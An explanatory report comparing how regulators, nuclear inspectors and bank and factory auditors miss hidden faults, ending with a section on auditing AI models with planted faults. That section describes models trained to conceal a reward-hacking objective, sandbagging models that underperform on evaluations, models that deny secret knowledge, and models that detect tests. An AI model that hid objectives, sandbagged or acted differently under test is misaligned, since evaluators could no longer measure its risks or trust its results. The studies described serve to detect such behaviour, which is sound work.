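SEC staff came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud several times. In an examination that began in 2003, they drafted a request for independent trading data from the brokers' self-regulatory body, but did not send it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In 2005 an SEC official requested records of Madoff's activity from a bank through which he claimed to trade. The bank replied that there had been no activity in the period in question, and the official did not follow up. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the Depository Trust Company, which holds shares for US brokers. He later told the Inspector General that he had expected this to expose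 him, but the investigators never checked the account with the depository.

Each of these checks would have compared Madoff's forged records with data he did not control. The examiners also did not share what they had learned with one another. The New York team found out from Madoff himself that colleagues in Washington had already been examining him. This would be unlikely to happen to the resident examiners who work inside large US banks.

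Harry Markopolos, an options specialist at a Boston investment firm, suspected Madoff of fraud without seeing any of his internal records. His employer had asked him to design a product that could match Madoff's returns, and he concluded that the strategy Madoff described could not produce them. Madoff claimed to buy shares in large companies and options that limited the losses, paying for those options by selling others that gave up some of the gains. Such a portfolio still loses money when the market falls, until the protection takes effect. A fund that invested through Madoff had reported only seven losing months in fourteen and a half years. Even if the options had reduced the chance of a loss to one month in five, there should have been about 35 losing months.

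Markopolos also calculated how many options Madoff would have needed and found that not enough existed. He sent versions of his analysis to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005. In the 2005 version, he listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". He also considered a second explanation, that Madoff was using knowledge of his brokerage customers' orders to trade ahead of them. Markopolos could show from outside that Madoff's story was false, but he could not prove which explanation was true.

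The SEC had enough access to uncover Madoff's fraud, but its examiners focused on whether he was trading ahead of his customers, the kind of misconduct they knew best. According to the Inspector General, investigators also discounted Markopolos because he was neither Madoff's employee nor an investor. Many of them were inexperienced, and they accepted evasive answers from Madoff, a prominent figure in the industry. Two publications had questioned his returns in 2001, but they could not compel him to produce proof of a trade.

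A regulator cannot open a full investigation whenever an outsider finds numbers suspicious, but asking the depository about the shares would have taken little effort and shown that they were not there. The scheme lasted until the financial crisis, when investors asked for about $7 billion back and Madoff could not pay.

### Inspecting what a government declares

International nuclear inspectors had also relied heavily on information from the governments they were inspecting. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments do not divert material to weapons. Before 1991, its inspectors mostly visited the sites a government had declared, measured the nuclear material there and compared it with the government's accounts.

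In Iraq, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. As late as November 1990, they found all the declared reactor fuel in place. They were right about the fuel, but their checks did not cover the nuclear weapons work Iraq was doing in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites it had never declared. The agency had a legal right to request special inspections elsewhere, but it had little information about where to look and had never used that right to visit an undeclared site.

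After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to let inspectors go anywhere. The inspectors also received better leads, including information from a defector and US satellite images. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers kept a team out of a military site and fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed trucks driving away with equipment for enriching uranium. That September, another team found documents on the design of a nuclear bomb. Inspectors had always been independent of the Iraqi government, but now they had much wider access and knew where to look, though few governments would accept such terms without losing a war.

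In North Korea, inspectors found evidence at a declared site that contradicted the government's account. North Korea had told them in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the plant, including traces wiped from surfaces, and had laboratories date them. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, gradually decays into americium. Chemical separation removes any existing americium, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 turns into americium within one year, and about 13.5 per cent within three. The samples had several different ages, so North Korea must have separated plutonium more than once.

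Access to the plant was essential, because nobody could have taken those samples from outside. But the inspectors discovered that North Korea's declaration was false only because they collected their own data instead of relying on the operators' logbooks. The samples could not show how much plutonium North Korea had made. US satellite images pointed to two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, which might have answered that question. The agency asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused, so the inspectors could not establish the size of the stockpile. The following month, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

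The discovery in Iran started with outsiders. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, publicly named secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak and described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. Analysts at a Washington think tank then studied commercial satellite images and concluded that Iran was probably building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The images could show large underground halls but not what Iran planned to put in them.

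IAEA officials visited Natanz in February 2003 and saw centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran said it had not yet used any nuclear material to test them. The agency also wanted to take samples at a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company, where it suspected Iran had run such tests. Iran delayed for months and renovated the building, but samples taken that August still contained traces of enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges with uranium there. It blamed some of the particles on contaminated second-hand parts from abroad, and the agency later found that the evidence largely supported this.

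The exiles wanted to discredit the Iranian government, and some researchers suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave them the information about Natanz. Some of their later claims did not hold up. An evaluator can still use a lead from such a source if its inspectors have enough access to check the lead, because the finding then depends on what they see and measure for themselves.

Inspectors with access can also show that an accusation is false. Before the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US and British governments claimed that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. IAEA inspectors returned, visited the suspected sites and found that documents supposedly recording a purchase of uranium from Niger were forged. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived programme. The invasion began later that month, and the American-led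 search that followed found no such programme either.

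## Inspectors who return to, or work inside, the organisation they inspect

The nuclear inspectors in Iraq and Iran came from abroad and left again. Many other inspectors visit the same factory or bank year after year, and some work on site. Inspectors often report fewer violations when they return, even though knowing the place and its staff ought to help them find what is hidden.

The fall in reported violations has three possible explanations. The inspector may have become lenient, still seeing violations but not reporting them because he knows the manager. He may have become habituated, looking only where he found trouble before and missing violations elsewhere. Or the organisation may have fixed its faults after the first visit, leaving fewer violations to find. In DeAngelo's terms, leniency lowers the chance of disclosure and habituation lowers the chance of discovery.

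The number of violations reported cannot show which explanation is right, but later events can help.

| Explanation for fewer findings | When a new inspector takes over | Later accidents, recalls or failures |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Findings rise again | No fewer, possibly more |
| Habituation | Findings rise again | No fewer, possibly more |
| Real improvement | Findings stay low | Fewer |

Leniency and habituation look the same in this table. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know which violations were missing from the reports. A lenient inspector might stop citing a blocked fire exit that he had cited the year before, while a habituated inspector would go straight to that exit and miss a new problem on the floor above.

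### Returning auditors in supply chains

Brands often hire auditing firms to check working conditions at factories they buy from but do not own. In 2012, weeks after auditors certified a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for the same list of violations everywhere, including child labour, underpayment and missing emergency exits, and found 6.5 on average. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results.

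| Feature of the audit | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| Team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| Supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Seven more training courses for the best-trained member | About one more violation |

A returning auditor made a difference of about 0.3 violations per audit, much less than the number of earlier audits did. After the researchers allowed for returning auditors and for follow-up audits with a narrower scope, a factory's second audit still found 0.9 fewer violations than its first, and its fourth found 2.8 fewer. Most of this fall therefore had little to do with returning auditors. The factories may have improved or learned what to hide.

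The 4 per cent difference is harder to attribute to general improvement, because it compares returning auditors with new ones at the same stage in a factory's history. The auditing firm is also less likely to have sent returning auditors to the better factories, because it assigned staff mainly by language and availability. But a factory might have fixed what a particular auditor cared about and neglected the rest, and Short and colleagues say they cannot identify the mechanism.

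The researchers in Gujarat checked audits against a second measurement, but nobody did that for these audits, so the study shows differences in what auditors reported, not in how much they detected. The effect of who paid also looks small compared with the gains from the Gujarat reforms. One reason may be that the buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid had less power over the auditor than a Gujarati plant that had hired its own.

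The differences between male and female auditors may partly reflect access. Auditors told the researchers that most factory workers were women and spoke more openly to other women. Every team had permission to interview the workers, but some teams probably learned more from them.

### What happens when a new inspector arrives

Restaurant inspections in Florida provide a better test, because the state often replaced a restaurant's inspector and later kept the replacement. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) studied 426,831 unannounced inspections of 60,976 restaurants between 2004 and 2010. Inspectors on their first visit to a restaurant reported 9.4 violations on average, 27 per cent more than the 7.4 reported by returning inspectors.

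The number of violations recorded at a restaurant jumped when a new inspector arrived, dropped sharply on that inspector's second visit, and then changed little until the next new inspector arrived, when it jumped again. This pattern suggests that cleaner conditions alone don't explain the drop.

But restaurants could also have improved selectively. Suppose one inspector cares most about bathrooms and the next about food temperature. A restaurant that expects the first to return will scrub the bathrooms, and if the second comes instead, she will find warm refrigerators. Both inspectors have done their jobs, and the restaurant has improved, but only in the areas it expected to be checked.

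Jin and Lee tested this by estimating how strict each inspector was across all the restaurants he or she visited, then controlling for the difference in strictness between the outgoing and incoming inspectors. Newcomers still reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations than an inspector on a second visit. Jin and Lee attribute the remaining gap, about half to two-thirds of the original, to inspectors paying less attention once they know a place.

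The researchers also considered whether the state was sending new inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants. Restaurants mostly got a new inspector because the previous one had left or the agency had hired someone, which no restaurant could control. The pattern remained when the researchers looked only at those changes.

Jin and Lee's case against leniency is weaker. They argue that restaurants had little reason to bribe an inspector, since only 1.6 per cent of routine inspections led to a fine, and the fines averaged $861 and were set by a separate branch. A restaurant willing to bribe should also have done so on the first visit. This makes bribery unlikely, but an inspector may go easy on a pleasant owner without being paid. The timing is some evidence against that, because a friendship should develop over several visits, and most of the fall came by the second. Even so, Jin and Lee infer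 lower attention by eliminating other explanations, and did not observe what inspectors saw and chose not to write down.

Some of the newcomers' additional findings may also have been trivial. An inspector new to a kitchen might cite a cracked tile that a colleague had sensibly ignored. Inspectors in their first 30 inspections reported 18 to 27 per cent more violations than others, which could mean that they were alert or applying the rules too literally. To find out whether returning inspectors miss anything important, researchers need a measure of harm that does not come from the inspectors.

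### Recalls after repeat visits

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) covers 4,767 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and 2,863 medical device recalls from 2,244 plants between 2000 and 2006. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a later recall was 21 per cent higher after the same investigator's second visit and 57 per cent higher after the third. The risk should have fallen if returning investigators had been finding less because the plants were improving.

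Familiarity also made inspection results less informative. A good result on an investigator's first visit to a plant reliably indicated that recalls were less likely, but good results became unreliable as the investigator gained experience of that plant. To interpret a result, a reader would need to know how often the investigator had been there before.

According to the study's online appendix, returning investigators were about as likely as newcomers to conclude that a plant needed official action. Recalls became more likely without a matching rise in severe findings, so returning investigators were probably catching a smaller share of serious problems.

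Recalls are also an imperfect measure, because companies start many of them themselves, and a conscientious company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. Ball prefers them to violation counts because, as Today's Medical Developments quotes him, they are "hard to manipulate". The FDA may also send the same investigator back to plants that are already riskier. Plants whose devices needed the strictest form of approval did get more repeat visits, and the researchers allowed for this. They found no sign that a plant's previous inspection result affected which investigator came next. The estimate for third visits is less certain because the data contain only 171 of them.

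The study makes general improvement an unlikely explanation, but it cannot distinguish leniency from habituation. Siemsen suggests that familiarity lets the plant relax its standards, which could result from either. Jin and Lee come closest to separating all three explanations, because they could track the same restaurant as its inspector changed and measure how those inspectors behaved elsewhere. But they could confidently measure only improvement and differences in strictness. A decisive test would need planted violations or a second observer to record what the inspector looked at.

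When a new investigator takes over inspections of a plant, a change in findings may reflect the difference in strictness between the two investigators more than how well either knew the plant. Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, in *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, examined 14,162 FDA inspections of drug plants between 1990 and 2003 and found that some investigators were 30 per cent more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction, while others were 20 per cent less likely. They did not examine repeat visits to the same plant.

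### State and federal supervisors at the same banks

US banking law allows a similar comparison between whole agencies. A bank with a state charter has both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. At many of these banks, the two take turns doing the examinations. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* describes a cycle of 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size and condition. Both supervisors use the same rules to rate the bank's capital, loans, management and other matters from 1 (sound) to 5 (in danger of failing).

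*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. The main sample covers banks with less than $10 billion in assets between 1996 and 2010.

The fixed schedule supports a causal reading because the law determined whose turn it was to examine each bank. Weak banks could not pick the more lenient supervisor, and the stricter supervisor could not go where it expected trouble. Changes in the banks themselves could explain the pattern only if banks deteriorated whenever a federal examination was due and recovered in time for the state's, which is hardly plausible across thousands of banks.

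The banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital, under federal supervision than under state supervision. They presumably already had some of those bad loans under the state supervisor but had not reported them.

Agarwal and colleagues (2013) found that banks were more likely to get into severe difficulty later if the state had been more lenient towards them than the federal supervisor had been. This suggests that the state's milder ratings left out real trouble, rather than that federal supervisors were too harsh.

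Both supervisors kept returning to the same banks, so the study shows the effects of closeness to local interests rather than of repeated visits. The researchers attribute the difference to the weight each agency gave the local economy and to its staff and funding. A state supervisor may hesitate to downgrade a bank that lends to half the businesses in town. It may also have too few examiners to find the bad loans, which is a problem of detection rather than independence. The study cannot establish precisely how much each factor contributed.

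The role of industry influence is less settled. In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, could explain some of the differences between states. In the 2013 version, they found no support for corruption as an explanation, including regulators' hope of a later job at a bank. The two statements are compatible because an agency can be captured without being corrupt, but the emphasis changed.

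### Examiners with a desk in the bank

Federal examiners work year-round on the premises of the largest US banks. Anthropic has compared embedding outside evaluators in AI companies to this arrangement. The examiners can attend meetings, read internal reports and question staff at short notice, but they depend every day on the cooperation of the people they supervise.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had not done more to prevent the financial crisis. He and his team interviewed people in the organisation and reported that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks. The supervisors therefore looked for problems less aggressively and did not follow up forcefully on those they found. One person told the team that within three weeks of starting the job, they could see that the banks had captured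 the supervisors.

Beim found that much of the pressure came from within the New York Fed. Examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, and their findings weakened as layers of management sought consensus. He recommended hiring people willing to speak up and encouraging them to do so. Moving examiners to a different bank every few years would not stop managers at headquarters from toning down their reports.

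These recollections were gathered after a disaster, with no comparison group, so they cannot show that working inside the banks caused the deference. Supervisors who visited twice a year might have deferred just as much. But a later dispute involved the same kind of pressure. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She secretly recorded meetings, including one in which a superior pressed her to change that conclusion. She lost her job in 2012. The New York Fed rejected her claim that it had fired her over the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

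JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show a different weakness. Traders in the bank's chief investment office, including one known as the "London Whale", lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The *New York Times* reported that roughly 110 federal examiners worked at JPMorgan at the time, none of them stationed in that office.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed the New York Fed's part in this in 2014. New York Fed staff had recognised the JPMorgan office as a risk years before and planned examinations of it for 2008 and 2010. A separate Federal Reserve team had also recommended a full examination. None of these took place, which the inspector general blamed on competing priorities, limited resources and poor planning. The New York Fed had also failed to discuss the planned work with the Office of the Comptroller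 of the Currency, the main supervisor of that part of JPMorgan. The inspector general could not say whether the missing examinations would have exposed the faults behind the losses.

One of the causes was that the New York Fed lost much of what it knew about the investment office when it reorganised its supervision in 2011 and moved staff between teams. Rotation carries the same risk. New examiners may be less deferential, but they cannot pursue a suspicion that nobody has passed on to them.

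Banks can still behave worse when they are examined less. Kandrac and Schlusche, in a 2021 study, looked at US savings and loan associations after their regulator moved a district office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas in 1983. Most of the supervisory staff left instead of moving, and for some time the district carried out far fewer examinations. The rules had not changed, but lenders in the district took more risk than similar lenders elsewhere, growing quickly and putting more money into speculative property, and more of them later failed, at great cost.

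The failures alone would be weak evidence, because the 1986 collapse in oil prices ruined many Texan lenders anyway. The rise in risk-taking is stronger evidence, because the decision to move an office was unrelated to how those lenders were behaving. The study measures the combined effect of losing examinations and experienced examiners. It suggests that having an imperfect examiner who keeps returning is much better than leaving the post vacant.

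### Rotation and its costs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two to a site. They can walk through the plant unescorted and see how it runs from day to day. A long-standing policy limits them to seven years at one plant, with the stated aim of preserving their objectivity. Specialists from the commission's regional offices also inspect the plants, so the resident inspectors are not its only source of information.

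Keeping inspectors at a site full-time does not guarantee that they will detect a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over years while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant.

The restaurant and device studies suggest that a seven-year limit would come too late to prevent habituation. In Florida, most of the fall in reported violations had happened by the second visit, about six months after the first. But a restaurant inspector can look over a whole kitchen in one visit, while a nuclear inspector may need a year or more to understand the plant. The best time to move inspectors therefore depends on how long they take to learn the site, and nobody seems to have measured that for resident inspectors.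 A limit of several years may still protect against friendships and the hope of a job at the plant, which probably develop more slowly than habituation.

Jin and Lee simulated faster rotation by assigning Florida's inspectors at random within each district. In the simulation, more than 80 per cent of visits were first visits, compared with 27 per cent in practice, and reported violations rose by 11 to 18 per cent, depending on how serious they were. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one would have increased reports by 12 to 17 times as much as rotation did. That comparison may overstate the benefit of strictness, because the strictest inspector may also have raised the most false alarms.

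*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), an announcement from INFORMS, the study's publisher, says that rotating inspectors could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 per cent, for an extra $800,000 in travel. The estimate assumes that inspectors' familiarity with a plant caused the additional recalls, which the study makes plausible but does not prove. It also leaves out the drawbacks of sending inspectors who do not know the plant.

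Ball and colleagues also tested a compromise in which investigators may return to a plant but never make two visits in a row. About 73 per cent of the repeat visits in their data were consecutive, and recall risk rose with each of these. Return visits were associated with a lower risk when a colleague had inspected the plant in between, but there were only 423 such visits, and the FDA did not assign them at random. Still, the arrangement has a practical advantage over a complete ban on returning, because the agency keeps the first investigator's knowledge and also has a colleague check for problems that investigator may have stopped noticing.

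## Experiments on AI models with deliberately planted faults

Researchers who study inspectors usually have to infer what the inspectors missed from later recalls, bank failures or a second set of measurements. In an auditing game, researchers know what was missed because one team (the red team) planted the fault that the other (the blue team) tries to find. The organisers can also let the blue team search the same model again with more access, a comparison the field experiments in Gujarat and Indonesia did not make.

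In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one limited to black-box access.

One team's failure is weak evidence that access matters. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the black-box team. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure cannot show which of the two would have helped. The only model in the game was faulty, so the game did not measure how often the successful teams would have judged a harmless model faulty.

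### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, added harmless models to its own auditing games. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a blue team of three or four people to find models that were sandbagging, or scoring lower on a test than they could. Sandbagging could keep a dangerous skill from showing up in the tests that developers use to decide which safeguards a model needs.

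The blue team first played a trial game on simple models. For the final game, the red team prepared five harder models, two of them sandbagging. It gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages in the middle of an answer, so that strange behaviour alone would not identify a sandbagger. The final game had two phases with the same five models, and the blue team did not learn its results from the first phase before starting the second.

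| Stage | What the blue team could do | Hours of work | Sandbaggers caught | Harmless models accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game | Read transcripts, try prompts | 40 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game, phase 1 | The same, and examine internal activity | 160 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final game, phase 2 | The same, and retrain the models | 80 more | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In the first phase, the team judged only one of the five models correctly. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was a sandbagger. It was also 95 per cent sure that a model called Yew was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of the team's small trusted reference model, enlarged with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of that size to do better, so ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

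The team had the weights in both phases, so black-box access alone does not explain the failure. It used the weights to build probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes strongly flagged Cedar on many of the tests, but they also reacted to the harmless habits of some other models. The team could not tell which readings to trust, so it relied mostly on transcripts and prompts. Similarly, the SEC's examiners had within reach the information that would have exposed Madoff, but they did not act on it.

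The team caught Cedar in the second phase by retraining it. They took one test question Cedar had got wrong, trained it repeatedly on a correct answer written by a stronger model, and gave it the whole test again. A single example should teach little to a model that lacks the skill, but it can bring out a skill the model already has. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, and the team's confidence that it was sandbagging went from 25 to 96 per cent.

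The same phase led the team to drop a correct suspicion about the other sandbagger, Oak, which underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. The team ran out of time to train Oak on those challenges and trained it on two other tests instead. Oak's performance on the challenges didn't improve, and the team lowered its confidence that Oak was sandbagging from 93 to 49 per cent. When Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on one of the hacking challenges, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. They think this result would have persuaded the team that Oak was sandbagging, but would also have led the team to overestimate by how much, since Oak had been holding back only about 13 points.

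Some harmless models also improved after training. One gained 10 points on a difficult science test, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a reasoning test. A gain after training shows that a model could do better, but not that it had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An evaluator who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be can train it before measuring it, but there is still no reliable test of whether the model was concealing something or whether its developer had taught it to.

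Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and a single blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. The verdicts were also less clear-cut than they look in the table. To win, the team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for every sandbagger and at 50 per cent or less for every harmless model. The team gave the harmless model it cleared in the second phase a probability of 49 per cent, and Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence to win.

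### Tools that need only the model's answers

Human teams are hard to recruit and cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead, which let them run nearly 900 audits with each set of tools. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours are easy to notice, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in certain conversations, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questions a model and then submits ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any of them is right.

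| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access needed | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chat | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with prepared prompts | Control over the format of the input | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, with prepared prompts | The same | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the model's answer, with prepared prompts | The same | 51.6% |
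| The same three techniques, without prepared prompts | The same | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by another auditing tool, Petri | Chat | 30.9% |
| Internal activity pushed towards honesty | Model internals | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools all take the model out of its usual role of replying to a user. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may still reveal it when continuing a document or writing the user's messages. But these tools helped only when a second AI model prepared a wide range of prompts. When the auditing agent wrote its own prompts, it never used raw text in two-thirds of the audits where it could have.

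Sheshadri and colleagues call these tools black-box because they use only inputs and outputs. However, a public chat window does not normally let people write the model's half of the conversation. A developer that gives an evaluator only a chat window can therefore say it has granted black-box access while withholding the kinds of input that raised the agent's success rate from 35.5 to as much as 58 per cent.

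Tools that examine a model's internals did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models with the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Extra information can make an audit worse if it misleads the auditor. Pushing a model's internal activity towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the auditing agent then spent its time investigating them. In other cases a tool found the right evidence but the agent did not understand it. One planted behaviour was cheating on programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. A tool that examines the model's internal activity picked out signals connected with the inputs and outputs of competitive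 programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

Internal tools sometimes helped a lot. With chat alone, the agent noticed one model's bias against regulating AI in 1 audit out of 16. A tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable concepts raised that to 8, and another that describes the activity in words raised it to 14, though two of the black-box tools reached 15. None of the internal tools helped the agent detect a different behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Having the model write the user's messages exposed this behaviour in 14 or 15 audits out of 16, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked for Anthropic.

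Petri's conversations lowered the agent's overall success rate but helped it find different faults. In 64 audits of models that deferred to mistaken users, the agent succeeded 41 times with the conversations, compared with 17 with chat alone. For models that withheld information to protect animals, the conversations reduced its successes from 60 to 37. The agent relied too heavily on what Petri had collected and asked the models far fewer questions of its own. Two evaluators working separately, one with each method, might therefore find more than a single evaluator with both.

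These success rates come from a lenient test. The agent knew there was a fault to find, and it succeeded if any one of its ten guesses was right. There is also no false-alarm rate, because every model had a planted fault. If each successful list contained exactly one correct guess, and the agent had to report one guess without knowing which was correct, even the best tool would give a correct report only about 6 per cent of the time. A real evaluator that made ten accusations against a company, nine of them false, would soon lose its credibility.

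In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a simpler task. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying having it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third gave advice that assumed the user was a man or, in another version, a woman. The auditor wrote the opening words of a model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continued from there. A small AI model that saw these answers guessed the secret correctly more than 90 per cent of the time for both the encoded instruction and the user's gender. A coin toss would get the gender right half the time, and the guesser had five attempts at the instruction, so these rates are less impressive than they sound.

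Tools that read the models' internals also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues checked these tools by applying them to the original models, which had no secret. The guesser then did no better, apart from a small gain with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. So the tools were detecting real traces of the secrets. But nearly all the methods failed to extract the secret word by direct questioning. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so there may be no trace of the secret in its internal activity.

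In most of these cases, the right prompt can make the fault appear in the model's output. Cedar was harder because its poor answers closely resembled those of a model that really was weak. Reading more of its answers did not help, but retraining did, and the probes might have helped if the team had trusted them. How much an auditor gains from deeper access seems to depend on whether the fault produces output that a model without the fault would not. None of these three projects gave the auditors a model's training data or let them question its developers, so the projects cannot show how much contextual information helps.

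### What outputs can prove

In early 2024, Casper and colleagues argued against relying on outputs, when outside audits of the leading models had, as far as the public knew, examined little else. They first argued that an evaluator can try almost none of the possible inputs. A ten-word prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could take about 10⁴⁷ forms, so a fault with a rare trigger may never turn up. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no harmful answer, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3 in every 1,000 such prompts would. A model that answers a million such prompts a day could still give thousands of harmful answers daily.

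Evaluators can use only the prompts they think of, and a developer that knows the tests can prepare for them, as in fairwashing. An evaluator who sees only the final answer also cannot study the model separately from its filters, so a filter may hide a fault that will reappear if someone bypasses the filter.

With the weights, an evaluator can calculate which changes to an input push the model most strongly towards a harmful answer, instead of trying changes at random. The evaluator can also retrain the model to see whether an ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. Casper and colleagues add that internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. If nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes a conservative user from a liberal one, the model has no basis for treating them differently.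 That is stronger assurance than finding no examples of pandering in its outputs, provided that the evaluator's tools would have found such a distinction. The experiments above suggest that these tools still miss a lot.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask instead what minimum access an evaluator needs for a meaningful audit, and conclude that it is black-box access. They compare it with evidence about how the developer built the model. The same training data or method can produce many different models, depending on the developer's other choices. A biased dataset is therefore a reason to suspect that a model is biased, while a biased answer from the finished model can be "definitively attributed" to it. Testing outputs also lets the developer keep its code private and lets the evaluator use the same test on models that work differently inside.

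Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than their positions suggest. They describe black-box access as a minimum that will not always be enough, and agree that auditors can learn more about why a model fails from deeper access. The two groups differ over how much deeper that access should be. Cen and Alur consider access to the whole development process often unnecessary, and worry that audits tailored to each model's internals would not scale.

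Outputs have a more basic limitation for detecting wrongdoing. As Cen and Alur acknowledge, outputs cannot reveal what the developer intended or why it made its choices. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking system gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider could perhaps have noticed that angry posts did well. But the weighting, and the company's knowledge of its effects, became public only in 2021, through a whistleblower. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify the choice or abandon it.

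Cen and Alur also point out that a company has a reason to supply evidence only if the auditor presumes the company is breaking the rules until shown otherwise. They apply this to a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. The law calls for "statistically significant" results without specifying whether the auditor should presume compliance or violation, and a statistical test can reject a presumption but never confirm it. A clean result from an audit that presumes compliance therefore means only that the auditor could not prove a violation, which may be because the company gave the auditor too little data.

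The argument for relying on outputs is strongest when an evaluator finds a harmful answer, because that answer proves the model can give it, regardless of what is in the documents. Finding only harmless answers, even a thousand of them, proves much less, especially if the model can tell it is being tested.

### Models that recognise tests

Cen and Alur write that the results of a black-box AI audit are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, whereas members of a hiring committee can pretend to be fair while an auditor is watching. But they also say that how to ensure the evidence reflects the system people will use is an unsolved problem. They appear to have had dishonest developers in mind, but it has since become clear that a model can behave differently in tests without its developer's help.

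*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI, argues that this behaviour makes black-box tests unreliable for finding deception. Apollo, which tests frontier models for their developers, reports that recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have speculated in their chain of thought that they were in a test. An evaluator who can read the chain of thought can count such remarks, but the count does not show whether the model would have behaved differently without them.

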